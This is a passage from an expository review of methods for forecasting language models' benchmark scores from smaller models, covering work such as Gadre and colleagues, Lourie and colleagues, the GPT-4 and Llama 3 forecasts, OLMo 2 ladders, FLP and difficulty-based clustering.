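This is the most direct answer so far to the claim that nobody can predict an emergent ability from models that lack it. However, the forecasts look only a short distance ahead, and an error margin of 0.1 in loss is generous. In another experiment in the same paper, a 0.15 difference in loss corresponded to a 4.6-fold increase in parameters, so an error of 0.1 could mean misjudging the required model size by a factor of nearly three. Most of the forecasts were considerably closer than that, though on GSM8K one forecast between two successful ones fell just outside the margin.

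The method is meant to predict where improvement begins, not how high scores will go. It also requires training examples for the ability, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Each OpenLLaMA size was trained only once, so it is unclear how far the bend would move with another seed. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend. The extra training might speed up a change that was coming anyway, or it might only bring out knowledge the model already has.

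Snell and colleagues made one forecast beyond existing models, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 solved 0.04% of the problems on the first attempt, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test.

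## One set of 104 models and two readings of it

Snell and colleagues forecast when a single benchmark would rise above chance. An average over many benchmarks should be easier to forecast. In 2024, Gadre and colleagues reported that language models "scale reliably" when measured this way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the same trained models and found a predictable trend on only 39% of the tasks. ("Downstream" means measured on benchmarks rather than on text prediction.) The two results are compatible, because Gadre and colleagues forecast an average while Lourie and colleagues looked at one task at a time. It is harder to say how much of the irregularity comes from the models and how much from the tests.

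### From compute to average error

The 104 models have between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Gadre and colleagues trained them on three collections of mostly web text, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, with anywhere from 5 to 640 training tokens per parameter. They wanted forecasts that would also work for over-trained models, so they rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of training compute C and tokens per parameter M. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, the number of parameters N is √(C/6M) and the number of training tokens D is √(CM/6). If the exponents α and β are equal, substituting these gives

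L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η)C^−η

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. Over-training raises the curve, but the excess loss L − E still falls with the same power of compute.

Another formula converts the loss into the error rate, averaged over the tasks:

Err(L) = ε − k exp(−γL)

Here L is the loss on held-out C4 text, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. In terms of perplexity, the same law is

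Err = ε − k × perplexity^−γ

For the models trained on RedPajama, ε is 0.857, k is 2.21 and γ is 0.715. Halving the perplexity from 48 to 24 lowers the average error from 72% to 63%, and halving it again to 12 lowers the error to 48%. The improvement stops when the loss reaches its minimum, E = 1.84, where the formula gives an error of 26%.

The formula p^L for exact match, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used, is the special case where ε and k are 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer. Gadre and colleagues leave all three constants free because an average mixes many kinds of tasks.

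To make a forecast, they fitted the loss formula to five small training runs, and the error formula to the same five plus a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They then calculated a large model's loss from its planned compute and put that loss into the error formula. The table shows this calculation for RedPajama, using the rounded constants from the paper.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Perplexity | Average error |
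|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 million | 20 | 3.58 | 35.9 | 69% |
| 411 million | 20 | 3.17 | 23.9 | 63% |
| 1.4 billion | 20 | 2.79 | 16.4 | 56% |
| 1.4 billion | 640 | 2.54 | 12.7 | 50% |
| 6.9 billion | 20 | 2.46 | 11.7 | 48% |

### An accurate average and inaccurate single tasks

The six runs used to fit the error formula took 2.7 × 10^20 operations in total, about a twentieth of what it took to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model on RedPajama. The forecast of that model's average error over 17 tasks was off by 0.05% of the true value.

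That is about 0.02 percentage points, and some of that accuracy must be luck. One of the 17 tasks, BIG-Bench's Novel Concepts, has 32 questions, so a single extra correct answer there would have moved the average by 0.18 points. The other forecasts give a better idea of the method's accuracy. They missed by 0.14% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on C4, by 2.94% for the one trained on RefinedWeb, and by 3.6% for the heavily over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model. The largest miss is a little under two percentage points, which is still very good.

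Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. Gadre and colleagues also repeated the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter run. The table shows how far each forecast missed, as a percentage of the true error rate, with and without that run.

| Forecast | C4, with | C4, without | RedPajama, with | RedPajama, without | RefinedWeb, with | RefinedWeb, without |
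|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.42% | 0.05% | 10.64% | 2.94% | 15.79% |
| ARC-Easy | 29.0% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 26.1% | 15.4% |
| LAMBADA | 15.0% | 2.0% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.8% | 96.2% | 8.4% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| HellaSwag | 79.6% | 61.8% | 25.7% | 31.0% | 82.0% | 6.5% |

In HellaSwag, a model picks which of four endings best continues a short description. If the true error rate were 40%, a forecast that missed it by 80% of its value would be off by 32 percentage points.

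Removing the 1.4-billion-parameter run, the closest to the target, made the forecast of the average worse on all three corpora, as expected. But it improved eight of the twelve single-task forecasts. On HellaSwag with RefinedWeb, the error fell from 82% to 6.5%. A forecast that improves when its most informative model is left out is accurate mostly by accident. The likely cause is that three constants fitted to six noisy points can vary widely depending on which points are included.

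These results show only that six models are too few for this method to forecast single tasks. Magnusson and colleagues forecast each benchmark's accuracy at about 1 billion parameters from 13 smaller sizes, using the loss on that benchmark's own answers as an intermediate step. Their typical error was about 3 percentage points. However, they extrapolated over a shorter distance, since the largest of the smaller models had used almost half as much compute as the target.

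### How 17 tasks came out of 46

Gadre and colleagues tested their models on 46 tasks and built the main average from 17 of them. A task qualified if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 percentage points above chance. Because the rule uses only small models, the researchers did not choose tasks by how well the forecast turned out. But the rule excludes tasks on which small models still score near chance, such as MMLU, and a sudden jump would be most likely on those tasks.

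A few tasks also meet the rule for poor reasons. The testbed has 24 models of that size, and only one had to pass. On 32 four-choice questions, a guessing model has an 8% chance of scoring 10 points above chance. If 24 models guessed independently, there would be an 87% chance that at least one passed. Real models share many of their guesses, so the true figure is lower, but Novel Concepts may have qualified this way. PubMedQA, another of the 17, has answers of yes, no or maybe, yet the test suite sets its chance level at 0%. A model could pass by learning only to answer in those words. HellaSwag counts twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without.

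The good result apparently did not come from the selection of tasks. When Gadre and colleagues averaged over all 46 tasks, the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models still missed by less than 3%. The error also stayed fairly low when they made the selection strict enough to leave only six tasks, but it rose sharply with even fewer.

The result for all 46 tasks is less impressive than it sounds, because tasks that stay at chance are easy to forecast. Suppose 29 tasks stay at an error rate of 70% and the other 17 average 48%. A forecaster who gets the 29 right but misses the average of the 17 by 10%, or 4.8 points, misses the average of all 46 by only 1.8 points, or about 3%. The forecast would also go badly wrong if several of the 29 started to improve at a larger model size.

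### Six shapes

Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy on each of the 46 tasks against the loss on C4 and sorted the plots into six groups. This table gives their definitions, slightly shortened, with accuracies invented for illustration.

| Group | Definition | Accuracy in % as loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises with little variation around the trend | 30, 34, 39, 45, 52 |
| Inverse | Falls as loss improves | 52, 50, 47, 43, 40 |
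| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | 25, 31, 35, 29, 24 |
| Noisy | Rises but varies greatly around the trend | 28, 37, 31, 45, 38 |
| Trendless | Flat, or too noisy to show a trend | 25, 27, 24, 26, 25 |
| Breakthrough | Flat, then a sudden rise, then a plateau | 3, 3, 4, 41, 43 |

Of the 46 tasks, 18 (39%) were predictable, and the rest fell into the other five groups. CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic. Gadre and colleagues had already noticed this variety in their own plots. They describe ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, as following the exponential curve. Accuracy on a BIG-Bench task about computer-science algorithms appeared to change in a step, and accuracy on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, stayed near chance.

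The 17 tasks in the main average include CommonsenseQA and the algorithms task. The forecasts of that average were accurate even though some of its tasks did not follow the formula.

Lourie and colleagues sorted the plots by eye. They fitted the exponential formula to every task and reported how well it fits, but they did not use a numerical cutoff, arguing that researchers would disagree about that too. Sorting by eye is reasonable for showing that irregular curves are common, but it makes the 39% figure imprecise because the boundaries between some groups are unclear. The invented noisy series above goes down twice, so another reader might call it nonmonotonic. A task classed as trendless may turn out to be a breakthrough task once someone tests a larger model.

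Lourie and colleagues also did not hold out the large models and try to forecast their results, so a "predictable" task has a smooth trend but may still be hard to forecast. For example, ARC-Easy's curve has the right shape, but the forecasts that used all six runs missed its error rate by 5% to 29%.

### Which text to measure the loss on

The loss in the error formula has to be measured on a particular text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, measuring loss on either C4 text or code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups lay on the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but when it was measured on code, the models trained on C4 seemed far better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with one choice of text and the C4 models with the other.

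This comparison changes only each model's position on the horizontal axis, not its accuracy. C4 contains little code, so models trained on it predict code badly. Suppose a model trained on C4 and one trained on RedPajama both score 50% on HellaSwag and both have a loss of 2.8 on C4 text, but their losses on code are 2.5 and 1.5, respectively. If accuracy is plotted against loss on code, the C4 model appears to reach 50% with much less predictive skill, although it is worse only at predicting code.

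This is a strong argument against using a single loss to decide which training corpus is better, but a weaker one against forecasting, because Gadre and colleagues fitted separate constants for each corpus. They also gave a similar warning after noticing that models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on C4 text but not always the lowest task error.

The exponential shape was the same for loss measured on C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb, but these are similar kinds of text, so this was an easy test. On unfamiliar text, even forecasts of the loss itself had mixed results. For models trained on C4, these forecasts missed by at most 7.6% on German text but were often far off on code for the larger models.

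### The same benchmarks in another testbed

If a task's shape were a fixed property of the task, it should look the same in another set of models. Lourie and colleagues checked this with DataDecide, the testbed of Magnusson and colleagues. They took 200 saved checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured their loss on C4. Ten tasks appear in both testbeds. Lourie and colleagues single out three on which the trends differ:

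| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | Clean upward trend |
| BoolQ | Upward trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Upward trend | Upward trend with a different shape and amount of noise |

Gadre and colleagues' software offered fewer answer options in CommonsenseQA than the other version did, so guessing earned a higher score. The prompts, the number of worked examples and the model architectures also differed. Nobody has changed these one at a time, so it is unclear which of them turned a clean trend into an irregular one.

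Lourie and colleagues do have an explanation for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They say the DataDecide models cover too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. They may have narrowed that range further by using no checkpoints past 40,000 training steps, since the largest DataDecide models trained for about 69,000. Magnusson and colleagues also found that their models had barely begun to learn BoolQ. A study can therefore miss a real trend on this task if the best models in its sample are too weak.

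### How much irregularity comes from the tests

The same problem affects the 39%. On 29 of the 46 tasks, no model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance, and the largest model in the testbed has only 6.9 billion parameters. Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores stay at chance until the loss has fallen far enough, so a flat line here may only mean that none of the models reached a low enough loss.

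Many of the tests are also very short. In Gadre and colleagues' list, 15 of the 46 have fewer than 300 questions. Two tests of gender bias have 60 each, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points at 50% accuracy. A modest improvement on such a test would look noisy or trendless even if the underlying trend were regular.

Only 13 tasks both have at least 300 questions and passed the rule for the main average. That makes 18 predictable tasks a fairly high number, since at least five of them must be very short or very hard for small models. But weak models and short tests can't explain every case where accuracy failed to rise smoothly. It didn't rise smoothly on CommonsenseQA, which has 1,221 questions, or on the algorithms task, which has 1,320, although both passed the rule.

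At least one task had a faulty answer key. Lourie and colleagues point out that the test suite's version of SIQA, which asks about social situations, marked wrong answers as correct until a later release fixed the error. Gadre and colleagues used the faulty version in at least some of their experiments. Lourie and colleagues set SIQA aside because a wrong key can make an improving model look as if it is getting worse.

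Changing the score can make small models better predictors of larger models' performance on some tasks that are too hard for the small models. Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training corpora would give the better 1-billion-parameter model on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems. Predictions based on the small models' accuracy were hardly better than chance, but those based on the probability the models assigned to the correct answer were right about 80% of the time. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

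Poor training settings are another possible cause. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried different combinations of settings, such as learning rate, at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could not estimate even the scaling law for loss. The law became visible with 64 combinations, and the estimate became accurate with 256. Gadre and colleagues trained 435 models to search for good settings, but only at 20 tokens per parameter.

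Bad settings explain a poor forecast of the loss better than they explain the irregular shapes. A badly tuned model has a higher loss and answers fewer questions correctly, so it may land further back on the same curve of accuracy against loss. The 2026 paper still describes benchmark trends as unreliable and repeats the 39% figure.

### What averaging removes

Averaging smooths out jumps that happen at different points and also reduces random error. Reducing that error matters more for a forecast than for a chart because extrapolation magnifies it.

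Suppose a forecaster draws a straight line through a task's scores for the 411-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter models and extends it to the 6.9-billion-parameter one. With the losses in the first table, 3.17, 2.79 and 2.46, the forecast is 1.9 times the score of the 1.4-billion-parameter model minus 0.9 times the score of the smaller one. Magnusson and colleagues trained their largest models with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points between runs. If each score has a random error of that size, the forecast has a standard error of

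2 × √(1.9² + 0.9²) = 4.2 points

If the forecaster first averages 17 tasks whose errors are independent, the random error shrinks by a factor of √17, or about 4.1, and the standard error of the forecast falls to 1.0 point. With 46 tasks, it would be 0.6 points.

Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the line has to run through the 154- and 411-million-parameter models and extend about twice as far. The two multipliers grow to 2.75 and 1.75, and the standard error rises to 6.5 points for a single task and 1.6 for the average.

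Independence is the weak point of this calculation. If a training run turns out unusually well, scores on many tasks may rise together. With a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two tasks, averaging n tasks multiplies the standard error by

√(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n))

With 17 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, the forecast's standard error is 2.1 points instead of 1.0, and adding more tasks could not bring it below 1.9.

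Averaging doesn't help if the formula bends the wrong way beyond the data. That is probably what happened when Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter run. The resulting relative error on RedPajama was 10.64%, or about 5 percentage points, which is three times the 1.6 points that independent noise would typically produce.

A developer choosing between two ways of training a model can often use an average score, because only the ranking matters. Gadre and colleagues' forecasts put their nine largest models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Magnusson and colleagues found that a formula may not even be needed. They ranked their 25 corpora by the average score of models with 150 million parameters, which took about 2% of the compute used for the 1-billion-parameter models. This ranking picked the better of two corpora about 80% of the time, and none of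 eight ways of fitting a scaling law did better for the same compute.

The choice was much less reliable for a single benchmark. On ARC-Easy, small models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target gave useful rankings. On BoolQ, the rankings were hardly better than chance until Magnusson and colleagues used partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter target models.

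## Forecasting the scores of GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2

Before an expensive training run, developers would like to know how the finished model will score. Several groups have published such forecasts, based on models trained with a small fraction of the compute. These forecasts are a harder test of predictability than a smooth curve through existing results, provided the forecaster didn't already know the answer. A forecaster who works after training may, even unintentionally, choose the formula, benchmark or small models that turned out to work. Registering the forecast before training prevents later adjustments. Of the groups whose benchmark forecasts are described below, only OpenAI reports registering its forecast, for GPT-4, in advance.

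### GPT-4 on part of HumanEval

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula is

−mean of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the mean runs over a chosen set of problems. It has the same shape as the formula that Hu and colleagues used for pass rates, with compute in place of parameters. Suppose the left side is 3.2 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The typical pass rate, exp(−3.2), is then 4%, and three tenfold increases raise it to 20%, 45% and 67%.

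The logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined, so the formula works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began.

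The published chart shows only the third easiest of the six groups, and OpenAI calls that prediction very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. It doesn't disclose numerical prediction errors or GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders can't check how good the forecasts were.

This quantity leaves out 15 problems, or 9% of HumanEval, so even a perfect forecast of it would not predict the benchmark score. GPT-4 might have solved none of those problems or all of them. A sudden new ability would also be most likely to show on them.

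Averaging the logarithms of pass rates also gives a different result from averaging the pass rates themselves. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%. The average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of only 9.5%, because the logarithm gives so much weight to the hard problem. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the full benchmark, but OpenAI published no forecast of that score.

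The forecast is still impressive for how far it extrapolated. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, and that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On the hindsight neglect task, for example, performance declined with scale among smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10^25 operations in training. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the Llama Team (2024) used two-step prediction to forecast the model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. The team first predicted the model's task loss, its loss on the benchmark's correct answers, and then converted that loss into accuracy.

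For the first step, the team trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations per run. At each compute budget, it identified the model size with the lowest loss on general text. It then fitted a straight line to these models' normalised task loss against training compute, on a logarithmic scale, and extended the line to the 405-billion-parameter model, which used 3,800 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

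The second step used a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to relate task loss to accuracy. The upper half of such a curve is hard to predict from small models, as the invented tests A and B in the first section illustrate. The Llama Team therefore added results from Llama 2, the previous generation, whose largest model had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The Llama 2 models had a different tokenizer and different training data, so this step relies on the same relationship holding for both generations.

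The forecast required less extrapolation than the factor of 3,800 suggests. The team extended the loss line that far using small runs alone, but to convert loss to accuracy it also had the Llama 2 results, which were much closer to the target. A developer with no earlier large models would have to use another developer's results for that conversion.

The Llama Team reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final accuracy, but doesn't give the error as a number. ARC-Challenge is also an easy test of the forecast for such a large model, because the score was likely to be close to the maximum. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% on it after fine-tuning. A forecast of 93% would have been only about four points too low, but would have implied more than twice as many wrong answers. The team says that its method can predict a score before training starts, but doesn't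 say that it recorded this forecast then. It shows no forecasts for other benchmarks.

### Two-step prediction for OLMo 2

Bhagia and colleagues described the method much more fully when they forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The models had 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. To make the forecasts, they trained a "ladder" of small models with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each at several lengths of training. The whole ladder used about 1% of the compute needed for the two OLMo 2 models.

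Their first equation is the Chinchilla formula, applied to task loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before, but all five constants have to be fitted again for each benchmark. The Llama Team could use compute alone because its flagship model was close to the optimal size for its compute budget. The OLMo 2 models were trained on roughly 570 and 385 tokens per parameter, far more than the compute-optimal 20, and a formula that separates N from D can account for this difference.

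The second equation is a sigmoid:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the accuracy at very high loss, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. To make a forecast, Bhagia and colleagues put a target model's N and D into the first equation and the resulting loss into the second.

How much an error in the loss matters depends on where the model lands on the sigmoid. Take an invented benchmark with b = 25%, a = 70%, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.8:

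| True loss | Forecast loss | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 92.3% | 91.6% |

An error of 0.03 costs four points in the middle of the curve and less than one near the top.

On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts for both models were within two percentage points of their actual scores. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. For MMLU, the forecasts of the task loss were off by 0.2% and 1.3% of its value for the two models. Converting the true loss to accuracy gave errors of 0.3% and 0.5%, and the complete forecasts were off by 0.7% and 1.3%.

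The successful forecast on MMLU applies only to the version of the test that scores the text of each answer. Bhagia and colleagues used that version because small models score close to chance when they have to choose the letter of the answer. Scores on the lettered version might still jump as models grow.

These forecasts were retrospective. Bhagia and colleagues also compared several versions of their method by how well each predicted the two target models, and they recommend the version that predicted best. A proper test would be to apply that version, unchanged, to a third model.

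Errors can also accumulate over the two steps. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), from Apple, found that fitting accuracy directly to compute extrapolated better because it avoids this accumulation.

### Fluctuation as a warning

The four benchmarks with large errors often had scores that fluctuated a lot. Bhagia and colleagues used this fluctuation to judge which benchmarks a developer can hope to forecast, measuring how much the task loss and accuracy varied between the last few checkpoints of a training run. A model changes little over so few checkpoints, so most of the variation is noise. If accuracy goes 48%, 52%, 47%, 51% over four neighbouring checkpoints, the final score depends partly on when training happened to stop.

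Fluctuation hurts a forecast in two ways. It shifts the points used to fit the curves, and extrapolation magnifies those shifts. It may also put the target model's final score a few points above or below its trend, so that even the right curve would miss. Training more small models helps with the first problem but not the second. Bhagia and colleagues found that forecasts tended to get worse when they used fewer small models.

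The check takes little compute, since a developer can run it on a small model before deciding whether to trust a forecast for a large one. But it detects only noise. If every small model scores at chance on a benchmark, the scores may be steady and still start to rise at some larger size. An average error of 6.9 points also seems too large for noise alone, so some of the fitted curves probably had the wrong shape beyond the range of the data used to fit them.

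### FLP and the use of checkpoints

On harder benchmarks, most small models score at chance, so they provide no useful data for the second step. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters. On most of their benchmarks, only three of the 12 did better than guessing by the end of training.

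Their method, FLP, gets more points from the same models. It goes from training compute (FLOPs) to pretraining loss, and from that loss to performance:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

score = w₀ + w₁L

C₀, α, w₀ and w₁ are fitted constants, and w₁ is negative because a lower loss means a higher score. The first equation uses only finished models, since a half-trained model has a higher loss than a finished model could reach with the same compute. For the second, Chen and colleagues saved up to 30 checkpoints per model and kept those that scored at least 5 points above chance. They could include unfinished models here because, as Du and colleagues had found, models with the same loss tend to have similar scores once they pass a task's threshold.

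The second equation is a straight line, so it can't describe the flat stretch before the threshold or the levelling-off near the ceiling, though it is a reasonable approximation for a short distance in between. With w₀ = 150 and w₁ = −40, for example, a loss of 2.5 gives a plausible accuracy of 50%, but a loss of 1.2 gives an impossible 102%.

The experiment extrapolated only a short distance, to two targets with 7 and 13 billion parameters that used about 5 and 10 times as much compute as the largest small model. FLP's forecasts of their scores on six benchmarks were within 5% of the true values for the 7-billion-parameter target and within 10% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Part of the larger error may come from the training set-up. The small models and the 7-billion-parameter target had about 180 training tokens per parameter, whereas the 13-billion-parameter target had only about 97,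 and the first equation doesn't account for that ratio.

FLP predicted scores clearly better than a direct fit from compute to score. Chen and colleagues also tried GPT-4's formula, which gave unstable forecasts on HumanEval and TriviaQA, and the Llama 3 method, which failed on their data. Neither comparison is quite fair to the original method. OpenAI had averaged logarithms over selected problems, while Chen and colleagues applied the formula to whole benchmark scores. The Llama Team had the Llama 2 models to help fit its sigmoid. Chen and colleagues had less data, which they suggest explains the failure.

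FLP could not forecast MMLU scores at first, because all 12 small models scored at chance. Chen and colleagues could forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's score, with an error of 3.5%, only by using checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. FLP makes better use of models that have begun to learn a task, but it needs at least one such model. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method works with models that haven't begun to learn the task.

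A single average loss also becomes an unreliable predictor of scores when the training data varies. If a developer replaces some ordinary text with code, the loss on code falls and the loss on text rises, so the average may hardly move even when the scores change a lot. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted separate losses for five kinds of text and fed them into a small neural network. The network predicted most scores to within 10% for models trained with various shares of code, but its error on TriviaQA was 20% to 30%. When all the models trained on the same data, the five losses moved together, and using them gave worse forecasts than using the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further by giving a neural network the losses on individual tokens, on the grounds that averaging discards useful information.

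### Sorting questions by difficulty

All these methods fit one curve to a whole benchmark, although accuracy may improve at very different rates on different questions. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance sort the questions before fitting curves. They trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model that needed 27 times as much compute as the largest of the eight.

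Each small model answers each question 100 times, which gives a pass rate. A question's pass rates, in order of model size, describe how it responds to scale. One question might have 0.00, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.35 for four sizes, and another 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80. A clustering algorithm puts questions with similar sequences together, in groups of at least ten. Xu and colleagues then fit a curve to each group:

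accuracy = g + (1 − g) × exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

C is training compute and g is the accuracy from guessing. The constants a and b determine how accuracy grows, and c lowers the maximum accuracy, for example because some questions are ambiguous.

The grouping matters for the reason given in the discussion of GPT-4. The formula assumes that the average loss on the answers follows a power law, then converts this average into a pass rate. The result is far too low when questions differ in difficulty as much as the two in the GPT-4 example, but the error nearly disappears when the questions in a group are about equally hard. For two questions with pass rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 54.8%, while the true average is 55%.

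Xu and colleagues remove questions that no small model solved, questions that belong to no group, and whole groups whose fitted curve barely rises or has a very low ceiling. They forecast accuracy on the remaining "predictable subset", then use another fitted curve to convert that forecast into a score for the full benchmark.

The table shows the errors, in percentage points, of the final forecasts and of two simpler methods that Xu and colleagues applied to the same models. One method predicts the loss and then the score from the loss, as FLP does, and the other predicts the score directly from compute with an exponential formula.

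| Benchmark | Through the loss | Direct fit | Sorted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.39 | 4.00 | 2.68 |
| MATH | 6.95 | 3.86 | 0.79 |
| BBH | 2.33 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 5.81 | 0.68 | 1.97 |
| MBPP | 5.52 | 1.75 | 2.42 |
| AGIEval | 1.41 | 6.00 | 1.64 |
| DROP | 5.37 | 4.11 | 1.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.55 | 3.72 | 1.39 |
| Average | 5.29 | 3.10 | 1.55 |

BBH is a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks, AGIEval consists of human exam questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Sorting by difficulty gives the most accurate forecast on only five of the eight benchmarks, but its worst error is 2.68 points, against 9.39 and 6.00 for the other two methods. That consistency is useful to a developer who can't know beforehand which benchmark's forecast will be far off.

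The two simpler methods rank in the opposite order from what Chen and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues extrapolated further and report that models of different sizes could have different accuracy at the same training loss, which undermines any conversion from loss to score.

The 1.55 figure probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Xu and colleagues tried four other clustering algorithms on the same target and got average errors between 2.5 and 3.4 points. Their forecasts for the 70-billion-parameter model after a further round of training on high-quality data had an average error of 2.18 points. For a model with a different architecture, they reused the groups from the first experiment, and the average error was 3.11 points on seven benchmarks, with a worst error of 8.11.

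The method applies to fewer kinds of benchmark than the list suggests. It needs benchmarks with many questions, and Xu and colleagues left out multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, the kind that Bhagia and colleagues forecast. The theory behind the method also assumes that each question has one correct answer and that the model answers directly, so it doesn't cover tests on which a model reasons at length first.

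### Mapping the discarded questions back

The share of questions in the predictable subset was 94% for MMLU-Pro, 77% for MATH and only 53% for BBH. If that share is s, the full score is

s × (accuracy on the subset) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on the rest)

The fitted trends supply only the first term, which covers the predictable questions. Suppose a forecaster expects 60% on the predictable part of MATH. The full score could then range from 46%, if the model solves none of the other questions, to 69%, if it solves all of them.

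Xu and colleagues narrow this range by assuming that the two parts are related in much the same way in every model. They plot the full score against the subset score for existing models and draw a smooth curve through the points, which must pass through 0% on both and 100% on both. They also include an outside model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, as an anchor because the small models' scores are too low to show how the full and subset scores relate at higher values.

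Much of the method's accuracy depends on the anchor. Without it, the average error rises from 1.55 to 2.65 points, and the error on MATH from 0.79 to 3.99. Qwen2-72B is also very similar to the target in size and in scores. Predicting that the target would match Qwen2-72B on every benchmark would have given an average error of 2.62 points, about the same as the full method without its anchor and lower than either of the simpler methods in the table.

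The method does more than copy the anchor. Qwen2-72B scored 5 points higher than the target on MATH and 6 points higher on AGIEval, and the forecasts for both benchmarks were much closer to the target's scores. Adding the same anchor to the direct fit hardly changed its average error. But a developer building the most capable model so far has no anchor at that level, and would have to extend the mapping curve as well as the trends.

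Setting questions aside also removes the cases that started the debate about emergence. If every small model fails a question 100 times out of 100, the large model may also fail it or may suddenly solve it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell when a model will begin to solve such questions. The mapping estimates how many it will solve, based on how other models did, but not which ones. If the new model acquired an ability that the anchor lacked, the forecast would miss it. This may not matter much to a developer who wants to know the overall score, but the discarded questions may be the important ones for a developer who wants early warning of a particular dangerous skill.

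### Forecasts registered in public

Marin, a project that develops language models openly, has started to publish forecasts before its training runs finish. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The team registered a forecast for the loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. It was based on models trained with 300 times less compute than the largest.

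The team then preregistered the loss for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. This model has 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252. The finished model's loss was lower, so the forecast was too high.

Both registered numbers are losses. Marin also forecasts MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores with a two-step method that draws on results from other developers' models, and converting loss to a score is probably the less accurate step. With the invented sigmoid used above for OLMo 2, an error of 0.2% in a task loss of 0.8 would change accuracy by about 0.2 points. Setting the ceiling at 90% instead of 95% would lower it by 2.5 points at the midpoint and by almost 5 near the top.

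## Apple's 130 training runs: fitting accuracy directly to compute

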